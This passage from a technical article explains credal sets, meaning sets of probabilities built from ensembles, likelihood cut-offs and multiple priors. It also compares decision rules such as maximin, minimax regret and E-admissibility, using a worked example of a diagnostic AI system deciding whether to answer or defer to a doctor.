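| Network 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Interval | 0.65–0.95 | 0.03–0.30 | 0.02–0.15 |

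Two credal sets fit these figures. The convex hull contains only the three predictions and their mixtures. The box contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within all three intervals. For example, the distribution with 0.65 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.15 for C is in the box but not in the hull, because only network 1 puts A as low as 0.65, and it gives B 0.30.

The difference can change a decision when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the system proposes A and earns 1 point if that is right, but loses 1 point if the patient has B and 4 if the patient has C. The expected score is 0.15 according to networks 1 and 2 and 0.84 according to network 3, so the lowest expected score in the hull is 0.15. At the extra point in the box, the expected score is −0.15. A cautious rule would therefore answer with the hull and defer with the box, even though answering is the better choice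 according to every network. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, use the box because it simplifies the calculations, and concede that it makes the sets "larger than necessary". If all mistakes lose the same number of points, only the lower probability of A matters, so the two sets lead to the same decision.

Adding a network to an ensemble can widen the interval but never narrow it, because the interval runs from the lowest prediction to the highest. Suppose the networks' predictions follow a bell curve around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The lowest of five predictions is then just above 0.75 on average, and the lowest of fifty is about 0.71. If the system defers when the lower end falls below 0.75, a hospital that used more computing power to enlarge its ensemble from five networks to fifty would see more deferrals without any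 new information about the patients.

The interval from a large ensemble can be too narrow because its members may share an error. Suppose a hospital records a diagnosis as right unless the patient comes back, and many patients with a wrong diagnosis go elsewhere. Every network learns from these records, so all of them may estimate about an 80% chance that a diagnosis is right when the true rate is 65%, and fifty networks will agree as closely as five. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish approximation uncertainty, about how close the trained model is to the best one of its kind, from model uncertainty, about whether that kind of model is suitable. Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting points can reveal some approximation uncertainty, but it reveals little about model uncertainty and cannot detect faulty records.

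For language models, the members are often small add-on networks called adapters.

### Every model that fits nearly as well

Löhr, Mohr and colleagues apply the same test to whole models, keeping those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to all the observed outcomes together, and its relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model. The credal set contains the predictions of every model whose relative likelihood is at least α, which was 0.15 in the earlier example of the two patients. In their example, a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best fit is a 60% chance of heads, and the true chance of 50% has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so the set includes the true chance if α is 0.8 but excludes it if α is 0.9.

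The method also works directly on counts, which allows a comparison with Walley's model:

| Right diagnoses | Walley's model, s = 2 | Relative likelihood, α = 0.9 | Relative likelihood, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.37–0.99 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.50–0.96 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.72–0.87 |

With α at 0.15, the system would defer even after 80 correct diagnoses in 100. These intervals allow for sampling error. In their later paper on risk-averse decisions, Löhr and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, the set is a confidence region by a theorem of the statistician Samuel Wilks. For a single success rate and a large sample, α = 0.15 corresponds to about 95% confidence. The conditions generally fail for neural networks, so the same α does not guarantee that confidence level for them.

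A large network has too many possible settings to search for all the ones that fit well enough, so Löhr, Mohr and colleagues approximate that set with an ensemble. They train one network as well as they can, then train others and stop each when it reaches a chosen fraction of the first one's likelihood. If the lowest fraction, α, is 0.6 and the ensemble has five members, the fractions would be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

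Löhr, Mohr and colleagues also initialise the networks so that each gives nearly all its probability to one class, with different networks favouring different classes. The intervals therefore start out running from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and they shrink as the networks learn. Untrained networks normally give roughly equal probabilities to every class, so without this change the ensemble would begin in close agreement despite having no information.

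The method was tested on sentence pairs, photographs and MRI scans that several people had labelled, with the distribution of those labels treated as the truth. Lowering α made the sets contain this distribution more often but also widened the intervals. On the sentence pairs, convex hulls of ordinary ensembles contained it relatively rarely, because the networks clustered around the best fit. A box around an ordinary ensemble came close to the new method on the sentence pairs and photographs, but it has no setting for adjusting the width of the intervals.

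Wider sets were worse, however, at telling familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.948 with α at 1 and 0.582 with α at 0.2. A low α lets in poorly trained networks, which disagree about familiar pictures too. An operator who wants intervals that contain the truth may therefore need a different α from one who wants to spot unfamiliar cases.

Another weakness of the approximation is that its handful of trained networks may include none that make wild predictions about patients unlike any in the training records. By definition, the full set includes such networks if they fit the records well, which is desirable because the records don't rule those predictions out. More recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to train an ensemble. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the definition based on relative likelihood, while the later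 method of Löhr and colleagues measures fit only on training cases near the new one.

### Several priors and several likelihoods

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights and updates it on the training data. Credal Bayesian deep learning repeats this with several priors and several likelihoods, where a likelihood is an assumption about how the data arise. Each prior-likelihood pair gives one prediction, and the credal set is the convex hull of these predictions.

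For the patient with five similar cases, the three priors compared earlier give an interval from 0.71 to 0.80. For the patient with 5,000, they give nearly the same probability, so the interval has almost no width.

Differences between likelihoods don't disappear in this way. Suppose a second likelihood assumes that the hospital records one outcome in ten wrongly, marking right diagnoses as wrong and wrong ones as right. An observed success rate of 80% then implies a true rate of 87.5%, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. If the set includes both likelihoods, the interval for the patient with 5,000 similar cases runs from about 0.80 to 0.875. It would stay there even after a million records of the same kind, because only checking the records for errors could narrow it.

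The method accounts for uncertainties that an ordinary ensemble ignores, but only those the designer thought to include. Choosing one sensible prior over millions of weights is difficult, and the method needs several. Each prior must also be combined with each likelihood, so three priors and two likelihoods require six sets of updated weights. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, note that these updates have to be approximate and take a lot of computing.

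### Networks that output a set

A network can also learn to produce the interval itself. In Credal Deep Ensembles, the network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. When Löhr, Mohr and colleagues tested this method, the two probabilities converged during training until the interval was nearly a point. They attribute this to the training objective, which favors moving the lower probability closer to the upper one.

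*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses a network that can assign weight to groups of classes as well as to single ones. Suppose it puts 0.60 on disease A, 0.25 on "A or B" and 0.15 on "A, B or C". The lower probability of A is the weight on A alone, which is 0.60. The upper probability is the total weight on A and every group that includes it, which is 1. The interval for B runs from 0 to 0.40. With ten classes there are 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network keeps only some of them, such as 20. If it can't distinguish between two diseases and their group wasn't kept, it can't represent that uncertainty directly.

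Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin use several networks trained from different random starts. Each network compares a new patient with the training cases and converts the number of cases in each class into a virtual count, which is small if the patient looks unfamiliar. It then adds 1 to each virtual count and divides by the total. With virtual counts of 10, 1 and 1 for three diseases, the first disease gets a probability of 11/15, or 73%. A second network might produce counts of 20, 1 and 1, which gives 21/25, or 84%. The convex hull of the networks' predictions is the credal set, so these two networks give the first disease an interval of 73% to 84%. The system abstains when the credal set's total uncertainty is too high.

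The width of this set mostly reflects differences between random starts. If a patient were so unfamiliar that every network found almost no evidence, all of them would give each disease a probability of about 1/3. The interval would be very narrow despite the lack of evidence, so a rule that deferred only on wide intervals would fail to defer. A rule that used the lower probability would defer, because 1/3 is far below 0.75, and so would one based on total uncertainty, which is high when the diseases are equally likely. Caprio and colleagues also assume that the true process lies within the hull, but a fault in the shared training data could make this false.

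### What the width measures

A probability interval's width can come from scarce data, randomness in training, or the designer's choices. One way to tell these sources apart is to ask what would change the width.

| Construction | More records of the same kind | More members | Main choices by the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley's model | Narrower, in proportion to 1/(N + s) | Does not apply | s, and which cases count as similar |
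| Range of an ensemble | Usually narrower | Same or wider | Number and variety of networks |
| Relative likelihood | Narrower, roughly in proportion to 1/√N | Same or wider | α, and the kind of model |
| Priors and likelihoods | Narrower, until only the likelihoods differ | Same or wider | Which priors and likelihoods to include |
| Networks that output a set | Depends on the training objective | Same or wider, if the set combines several networks | Training objective, groups of classes |

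Intervals of the same width can therefore call for different responses. If an interval of width 0.30 comes from Walley's model, the hospital needs more records. If it comes from an ensemble whose networks vary a lot between training runs, better training may be enough. If it comes from two likelihoods, someone has to find out how reliable the records are.

A narrow interval doesn't always mean that there is plenty of evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Joyce imagined an urn of biased coins in which every coin that favours heads has a counterpart that favours tails equally strongly. If someone draws a coin at random, its bias could be anything, but the probability of heads on the first toss is exactly 0.5 because the urn is symmetrical.

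### Belief inertia

All these constructions exclude some possibilities, whether by fixing s, choosing α or using a limited number of networks. This seems to conflict with the philosophical argument for credal sets, according to which the set should include every distribution compatible with the evidence. But a system whose set excludes nothing may never learn from new evidence, a problem that philosophers call belief inertia.

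Beta priors, a standard family for an unknown success rate, show how this happens. The prior Beta(*a*, *b*) has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the record. After 80 right diagnoses in 100, it gives the next one a probability of (*a* + 80)/(*a* + *b* + 100) of being right. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 7,999 this is 1%, and with *a* = 1,999 and *b* = 1 it is 99%. The set of all Beta priors includes some that give probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and others arbitrarily close to 1, so the interval is still 0 to 1. More records don't narrow it, because the set always contains priors with *a* or *b* large enough to outweigh them. The lowest expected payoff of answering therefore remains −3, and a system that goes by the lowest payoff would always defer. Yet the estimate from any one of these priors would eventually converge to the true rate, as Bradley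 (2022) explains in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*.

Excluding the most extreme priors isn't enough to restore learning. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder proves that if a set admits every prior whose initial probability lies within limits such as 0.1 and 0.9, every value between those limits remains possible after any amount of evidence. For example, a prior that starts at 15% and carries the weight of 1,200 imaginary cases rises only to 20% after 80 correct diagnoses in 100. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of a to b would restore learning, but that ratio only determines where a prior starts, so his proof applies to this limit too.

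Limiting a + b, the number of imaginary cases, restores learning. If the limit is 2, as in Walley's model with s = 2, the interval after 80 right diagnoses in 100 runs from 0.78 to 0.80. If the limit is 1,000, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.98, and at a success rate of 80% the system would defer until it had seen 15,000 cases. Bradley regards the speed of learning as a matter of "epistemic taste", which the rules of rationality don't settle. Vallinder thinks this concession removes much of the advantage of credal sets. Their defenders object to a single prior because it goes beyond the evidence, but a limit on a + b does too.

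Joyce and Walley accept that someone in complete ignorance can't learn. Someone with no view on how earlier diagnoses bear on later ones has no reason to expect the next diagnosis to resemble the last hundred. Walley's model includes a modest assumption about that connection. It starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for the next outcome, but not for every question about the sequence. With s = 2, none of its priors gives more than 1/6 to the first diagnosis being right and the second wrong, whereas the set of all possible distributions would allow any value. A designer who relies on this reply has to defend such assumptions for each application. Vallinder also argues that the inability to learn is much more widespread than Joyce allows, because someone who includes every prior compatible with no evidence will start with the widest possible interval for nearly everything.

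*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) describes another set of priors, which Walley proposed later. Each one mixes the same fixed prior with a small share of any other prior. If the fixed prior is uniform and the share is 10%, 80 right diagnoses in 100 give an interval from 0.78 to 0.81. But before any records come in, the interval is already as narrow as 0.45 to 0.55, so a system with no evidence would appear to have a good deal of it.

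Another option is to change the rule for updating the set. The usual method, the generalized Bayes rule, updates every distribution in the set on the evidence. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that this rule can't narrow an interval of 0 to 1 if the evidence has a lower probability above zero. This is because a distribution that gives a hypothesis a probability of almost 0 and the evidence at least 10% still gives the hypothesis a probability of almost 0 after updating. Dempster's rule can narrow such an interval, but none of the three rules in the paper both allows learning from complete ignorance and protects a gambler from accepting bets that together guarantee a loss.

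The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions dropping priors that predicted the evidence very badly. The prior with a = 1 and b = 7,999 has an expected rate of one right diagnosis in 8,000, so this rule would drop it once 80 of the first 100 diagnoses were right. The rule resembles the relative-likelihood method and also needs a cut-off. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead gives the members of the set different degrees of confidence, which change with the evidence. If those degrees are ordinary probabilities, though, a Bayesian can use them to average the members into a single distribution and no longer needs the set for choosing.

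Some defenders of imprecise probabilities do not start from priors. The philosopher Henry Kyburg based probabilities on known frequencies in groups to which a case belongs. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* (2024) argues that his system avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances. The system needs rules for deciding which group matters, for instance whether to compare a patient with everyone who has the same symptoms or only with those who are also the same age.

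### Arbitrary edges

Even when a set of probabilities can be updated on evidence, someone must choose its initial endpoints. A person who finds it arbitrary to say 80% rather than 79% may find it just as arbitrary to set the lower endpoint at 67% rather than 66%. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) presents this objection as a dilemma taken from the philosopher Susanna Rinard. Starting with the interval from 0 to 1 can prevent learning, but any narrower starting interval seems arbitrary.

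The bounds of a probability interval can affect whether an AI system refers a patient to a doctor. Suppose the system answers only if its lower probability of being right is at least 0.75, and it was right in 12 of 15 similar cases. Walley's model gives a lower probability of 0.75 with its parameter s set to 1, so the system answers. With s set to 2, the lower probability is 0.71, so the system defers. Both values of s are within the range that Walley recommended. If the success rate stays at 80%, the disagreement lasts until there are 30 cases.

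Blurring the edges of a probability interval still leaves the question of where they should lie. A fuzzy set gives each probability a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so that 0.70 might belong fully and 0.60 only partly. But one can still ask which is the lowest probability with any membership, and why membership falls off at that rate. A set of sets of probabilities raises the same question about which sets to include.

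Lyon replies that a number and an interval are both simplified models of a person's vague beliefs, and that a model can be useful even if its exact boundaries have no justification. He tested this with 350 people, who answered 30 questions about future events by giving a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Giving more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower intervals improved the group's forecasts by 7.6% on the Brier score, a measure of squared error, compared with weighting everyone equally. The widths therefore contained useful information, even though the participants could hardly have justified their exact endpoints.

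The problem with this reply is that defenders of a single probability can also say that 80% is a simplified model and that nobody should read much into the last digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, and that an interval can represent a suspended judgement while a single number can't. That argument supports using intervals in general, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between s = 1 and s = 2.

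A hospital can at least check how much its decisions depend on the value of s or α by running the same cases with several values and seeing which decisions change. A Bayesian can do the same with several priors. Another approach is to set the edges of the intervals using cases with known outcomes, as conformal credal sets do to decide how large the set must be. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate, which is easier to explain to a doctor than a value of s or α.

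## Decision rules for acting or deferring under intervals

Suppose the diagnostic system's chance of being right about a new patient lies between 0.60 and 0.96. With the running payoffs, answering is worth 4 × 0.60 − 3 = −0.60 at the bottom of the interval and 4 × 0.96 − 3 = 0.84 at the top, while deferring is worth 0. Answering is better than deferring above 0.75 and worse below it, and the interval includes values on both sides. Some decision rules still pick one option, while others can leave the choice open.

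### Rules that pick one option

The maximin rule, or Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff over the credal set is highest. The lowest expected payoff for answering is −0.60, compared with 0 for deferring, so a system using this rule defers. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rule to playing against an opponent who picks the distribution that hurts the player most. The maximax rule compares the highest expected payoffs instead, and a system using it answers because 0.84 is more than 0.

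The Hurwicz rule gives the lowest payoff a weight h, called the pessimism index, and the highest payoff a weight of 1 − h. Answering then scores 0.84 − 1.44h, so the system answers if h is below 0.58. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, mentions a proposal to interpret h as the decision maker's own probability that the uncertainty will resolve unfavourably. Under that interpretation, someone with an h of 0.5 decides like a Bayesian who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.96.

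Denœux cites an argument by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz for ignoring everything between the two ends of the interval. The argument concerns choices made in complete ignorance. One of their requirements is that splitting a possibility into two with identical payoffs should not change the choice. A rule that averages the payoffs over all possibilities violates this requirement. In Denœux's example, an investor who uses such a rule buys a different stock after splitting one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that any rule meeting their four requirements, along with some technical conditions, depends only on each option's worst and best outcomes. The argument is weaker for a credal set, which usually excludes many possibilities.

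Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest regret, which is the largest expected gain from having chosen another option instead. Answering has a regret of 0.60, which occurs if the rate is 0.60, and deferring has a regret of 0.84, which occurs if the rate is 0.96, so the rule selects answering. With only two options, this amounts to a threshold on the midpoint of the interval. If the advantage of answering ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the regret is −l for answering and u for deferring, so the rule selects answering when l + u is above zero. Here the midpoint of the rate interval is 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.75.

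Adding an option can change minimax regret's choice among the existing ones, even if the rule rejects the new option. Suppose the hospital could also send the patient to a specialist, which is worth 0.3 if the system's rate is 0.60 and −0.1 if it is 0.96. The regret of answering rises to 0.90, because at the low rate the specialist is better than answering by that amount. The regret of deferring to the doctor stays at 0.84, and that of using the specialist is 0.94, so the rule now sends the patient to the doctor instead of letting the system answer. Denœux gives a similar reversal among stocks and considers it a good reason to reject the rule.

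### Rules that can leave both options open

Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. The expected payoff of answering ranges from −0.60 to 0.84, which includes the payoff of 0 for deferring, so neither option dominates the other.

Maximality, which Walley introduced, compares options in pairs under each distribution in the set and keeps every option that no single other option beats under all the distributions. E-admissibility, which Levi defended, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution. Both rules keep both options here, because answering is better at 0.96 and deferring is better at 0.60.

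| Rule | Decision for 0.60–0.96 | When it answers, in general |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Defer | Lower probability above 0.75 |
| Maximax | Answer | Upper probability above 0.75 |
| Hurwicz | Answer if h is below 0.58 | Weighted average of the two ends above 0.75 |
| Minimax regret | Answer | Midpoint above 0.75 |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Both open | Answering is the only option left if the lower probability is above 0.75 |

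The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this indecision leads to paralysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection misses the point, because one reason for using sets is to represent options that the evidence does not rank. Such options are not tied, because raising the value of deferring from 0 to 0.05 would break a tie, but here all three rules would still keep both options. A working system still has to choose one for the patient, so it needs an extra rule.

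A natural rule is to defer unless answering is determinately better, meaning better under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's lowest, which is the maximin criterion. The paper gives axioms under which both standards use the same set of distributions. The objective standard can leave two options unranked, which maximin never does. When deferring has a fixed value, the deferral rule gives the same decisions as maximin.

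Levi's own solution was to add a second step, comparing the remaining options by how bad each could turn out to be. For this patient, that also means deferring. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* finds such a two-step rule very plausible, but argues that it breaks with expected utility theory more seriously than leaving some options unranked does.

Another possible tie-break uses the share of the credal set on which each option is best. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin propose measures of this kind in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. Answering is best at rates between 0.75 and 0.96, which is 58% of the interval's length, so under a majority test the system would answer. With two options and a single interval, this test gives the same result as minimax regret, since more than half of the interval lies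 above 0.75 exactly when the midpoint does. But measuring by length treats every rate in the interval as equally likely, an assumption that defenders of credal sets wanted to avoid.

### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that every maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Maximin choices are also maximal but need not be E-admissible. In *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) prove that the single option chosen by minimax regret is maximal. Any Hurwicz choice is maximal too, because an option that beats another under every distribution has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum payoff.

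Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Troffaes uses six bets on a coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, to show that the rules can disagree.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
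| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance removes only bet 4, whose highest expected payoff is below bet 5's certain payoff of 2.35. Maximality also removes bet 6, because bet 1 has a slightly higher expected payoff at every probability in the set. Bet 1 does not rule out bet 6 under interval dominance because their ranges of expected payoffs overlap widely.

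The rules disagree about bet 5. Bet 2 beats it if the probability of heads is below about 0.41, and bet 3 beats it if the probability is above 0.35. At least one of them is therefore better at every probability, so E-admissibility rules out bet 5. Maximality keeps it because neither bet beats it across the whole range. Maximin chooses bet 5 because its lowest payoff, 2.35, is higher than any other bet's. Minimax regret also chooses it.

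Troffaes suggests a reason to prefer E-admissibility. Someone who picks bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, more than 2.35. If such random choices are allowed, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, thinks such choices are rarely available in practice. He argues on principle that nobody should choose an option that is best under none of the distributions they consider permissible.

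The stricter rules take more computing. With ten options, interval dominance needs 20 expected payoffs, a lower and an upper one for each option. Maximality needs 90 values, one for each ordered pair of options, and E-admissibility requires solving ten optimization problems. Interval dominance never removes an option that the other two would keep, so a system can use it first to shorten the list.

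Even so, the list may be too long for a doctor to use. Nakharutai and colleagues therefore propose regret-based rules that return no more than a chosen number of options. A good shortlist can leave out the best single option. In one of their examples, the fourth option is the best single choice, but the best pair is the first and second.

### A threshold on the lower probability

In the choice between answering and deferring at a fixed value, maximin is Chow's rule applied to the lower probability instead of the usual estimate. This can change which patients the doctor sees. Compare three patients:

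| Patient | Estimate | Interval | Estimate above 0.75 | Estimate above 0.82 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.77–0.79 | Answer | Defer | Answer |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60–0.96 | Answer | Defer | Defer |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70–0.93 | Answer | Answer | Defer |

If a hospital raises the threshold on the estimate, the system defers on more patients in order of increasing estimate, starting with A. Under maximin, the system answers for A and defers on the other two. No threshold on the estimate could produce that result, because A has the lowest estimate. If every interval extended equally far below its estimate, both methods would rank the patients identically.

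However, the lower probability is a single number, so a system could store it and discard the rest of the interval without changing any of these decisions. A Bayesian with a sufficiently sceptical prior could produce almost the same number, because Walley's lower probability is the estimate that results from adding s imaginary mistakes to the record. The case for maximin here therefore depends on whether the lower end of an interval is a better score than the alternatives, which has to be tested by experiment.

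The upper probability still helps explain a decision. Maximin defers both when the interval is 0.60 to 0.70 and when it is 0.60 to 0.96. In the first case, deferring is better under every distribution, so maximality keeps only that option. In the second, the better option depends on the distribution. Troffaes notes that maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, whereas the three rules that can return several options never return more when the credal set shrinks.

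### Which answer, and whether to answer

A system usually has several possible answers, and choosing among them is a separate problem from deciding whether to answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) applies interval dominance to language models. The model rules out any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If one answer remains, the model commits to it. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers. The rule needs no threshold, which the paper presents as an advantage.

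But an answer can beat all its rivals and still be improbable. Suppose two networks assess three diseases:

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Network 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The lower probability of A is 0.40 and no other disease has an upper probability above 0.32, so the rule commits to A. Under the running payoffs, that answer has an expected payoff between −1.40 and −1.16, and deferring is better under both networks' probabilities. If the two networks gave identical probabilities, the rule would commit to the most probable disease unless there was a tie, even if, with ten diseases, its probability were barely above 10%.

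Under this rule, the system would also answer for the patient whose interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96, since no other disease can have a probability above 0.40. It answers whenever a disease's lower probability is above one half.

The remedy is to include deferring among the options and compare expected payoffs instead of probabilities. Interval dominance then rejects disease A in the example, because even its highest expected payoff, −1.16, is below 0.

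*Multi-label Chaining with Imprecise Probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2021) describes a standard rule for yes-or-no questions. The system answers "yes" if the whole interval for "yes" lies above 0.5, answers "no" if it lies below 0.5, and abstains if it includes 0.5. The threshold of 0.5 is the break-even probability when the penalty for a mistake is 1 point. An interval from 0.60 to 0.80 leads to a "yes" under this rule, but with the running example's penalty of 3, that answer could have an expected value of −0.60. With that penalty, the system should answer "yes" only if the lower probability is above 0.75, and "no" only if the upper probability is below 0.25.

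The penalty also determines whether deferring is E-admissible. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and the probability of A lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. With a penalty of 3, both answers are worth −1 when the probability is 0.5, so deferring is best there and is E-admissible. With a penalty of 0.8, both answers are worth 0.1 at that point, and at every other probability one of them is worth more, so deferring is never best and is not E-admissible. Deferring is still the maximin choice, because either answer could be worth as little as −0.44.

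Levi uses a pair of gambles with this structure to criticize maximality. Maximality keeps the safe option at both penalties, so it ignores a difference that he considers highly relevant. His argument also counts against maximin. A defender of maximin can reply that a system gains little from knowing that one of two answers is worth giving if it cannot tell which one.

When networks confidently disagree, whether E-admissibility allows a system to defer can also depend on whether the credal set includes mixtures. Suppose one network gives disease A a probability of 80% and another gives disease B 80%. Answering is best under each distribution, with an expected payoff of 0.2, but the best answer differs. If the set contains only these two distributions, deferring is not E-admissible. If the set is convex, it also contains the equal mixture, under which each disease has a probability of 50% and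 deferring is best, so deferring is E-admissible.

### When the doctor's reliability is uncertain too

The examples so far give deferring a fixed value, but a hospital may know less about its doctors than about its software. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that data on experts' performance are often scarce because human annotation is expensive. Estimates of their skill are therefore coarse. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that have to learn experts' accuracy from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. Experts' reliability can also change over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule then uses the expert's current chance of being right, so an old average may mislead.

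All three are reasons to use an interval for the doctor as well. If a hospital knows the outcomes of only six of a doctor's decisions, and five were right, Walley's model with s = 2 gives a probability between 0.63 and 0.88 that the next decision will be right.

Suppose the system is right with probability 0.80 and the doctor with probability between 0.70 and 0.95. For both, a correct answer scores 1 and a mistake scores −3, and consulting the doctor carries no penalty. Answering then has an expected score of 0.2, while deferring has one between −0.2 and 0.8. Under maximin, the system answers because the expected score from deferring could be as low as −0.2. Under minimax regret, it defers because the midpoint of the doctor's interval, 0.825, is higher than 0.80. It also defers under maximax because the expected score from deferring could be as high as 0.8.

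A cautious rule therefore does not always defer. Maximin favours the option with the better guaranteed value, which here is the system's own answer. People who prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's problem choose in the same way. A designer who adopts maximin to involve doctors more often may find that it bypasses the doctors the hospital knows least about. It may also prevent the hospital from learning more about them. If the hospital can see how a doctor's decisions turn out only when the system hands patients over, it will never find out that a doctor the system bypasses is right 95% of the time.

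The rule of deferring unless answering is determinately better now gives a different result from maximin. Answering is worse than deferring if the doctor's rate is 0.95, so under this rule the system sends the patient to the doctor. Under the opposite default, answering unless deferring is determinately better, the system would answer the case itself. The probabilities don't determine which default to use. Deferring by default makes sense if the doctor can order further tests or if the hospital wants to learn how good she is. It is harder to justify if the hospital has real doubts about her competence.

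When both reliabilities are uncertain, separate intervals may omit how they are related. Suppose the patient has either a common or a rare form of a disease. The system is right with probability 0.85 for the common form and 0.60 for the rare one, while the doctor's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.70. The intervals, 0.60 to 0.85 and 0.70 to 0.95, overlap, so interval dominance leaves both options open. Yet the doctor's probability is 0.10 higher for either form, which is worth 0.4 points. Maximality and E-admissibility compare the options under one distribution at a time, so they rule out acting and leave only deferring. A system that stores a separate interval for each decision maker can't make this comparison, because the intervals don't record that the two rates rise and fall together.

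### Are worst-case rules too pessimistic?

A common objection to maximin is that a small possible loss can outweigh a large possible gain. If the chance of being right lies between 0.74 and 0.99, the expected value of answering lies between −0.04 and 0.96. A system using maximin defers, giving up a possible gain of 0.96 to avoid a possible loss of 0.04. A single badly trained network in an ensemble can cause such a deferral.

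Some replies defend the rule itself. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that maximin follows from a short list of conditions on preferences. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which requires someone who is indifferent between two bets to find a mixture of them at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a person may be indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and many people would welcome that protection. A Bayesian who is indifferent between the two bets would value the coin toss no more than either bet.

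Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions acts as if applying maximin to some closed convex set of distributions. The theorem derives that set from the person's preferences and doesn't require it to contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. A hospital whose records allow any probability from 0.60 to 0.96 could consistently apply maximin to the narrower range from 0.76 to 0.90, and would then answer. How pessimistic the decisions are therefore depends on the set as well as the rule, but someone has to justify leaving out the rest of the range.

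Löhr and colleagues make the degree of caution adjustable through a cut-off α for how well a distribution must fit. When α is 1, only the best-fitting distribution remains and there is no aversion to ambiguity. As α approaches 0, the set expands to include every distribution, and the rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the worst possible outcome however unlikely it is.

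A second setting controls aversion to bad outcomes, which can matter even when the probabilities are known. It uses conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In one example from Löhr and colleagues, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, and a forecaster who cares only about losses above a certain size does best to report about 61% and 39%. They report that in classification, under distribution shift and in reinforcement learning, their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance. This is evidence that worst-case reasoning need not greatly reduce average performance when the set is well chosen, but it does not support maximin with an arbitrarily wide set.

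The case for deferring depends on whether the system's errors are independent or shared. Suppose 1,000 patients each have an interval from 0.60 to 0.96. If their true rates vary independently around 0.78, answering for all of them would gain about 120 points in total, and maximin gives this up by deferring every time. All 1,000 rates are very unlikely to be at the bottom of their intervals by chance. But a common cause, such as faulty records or a new variant of the disease, could lower them all together, however many patients there are, and answering would then lose up to 600 points.

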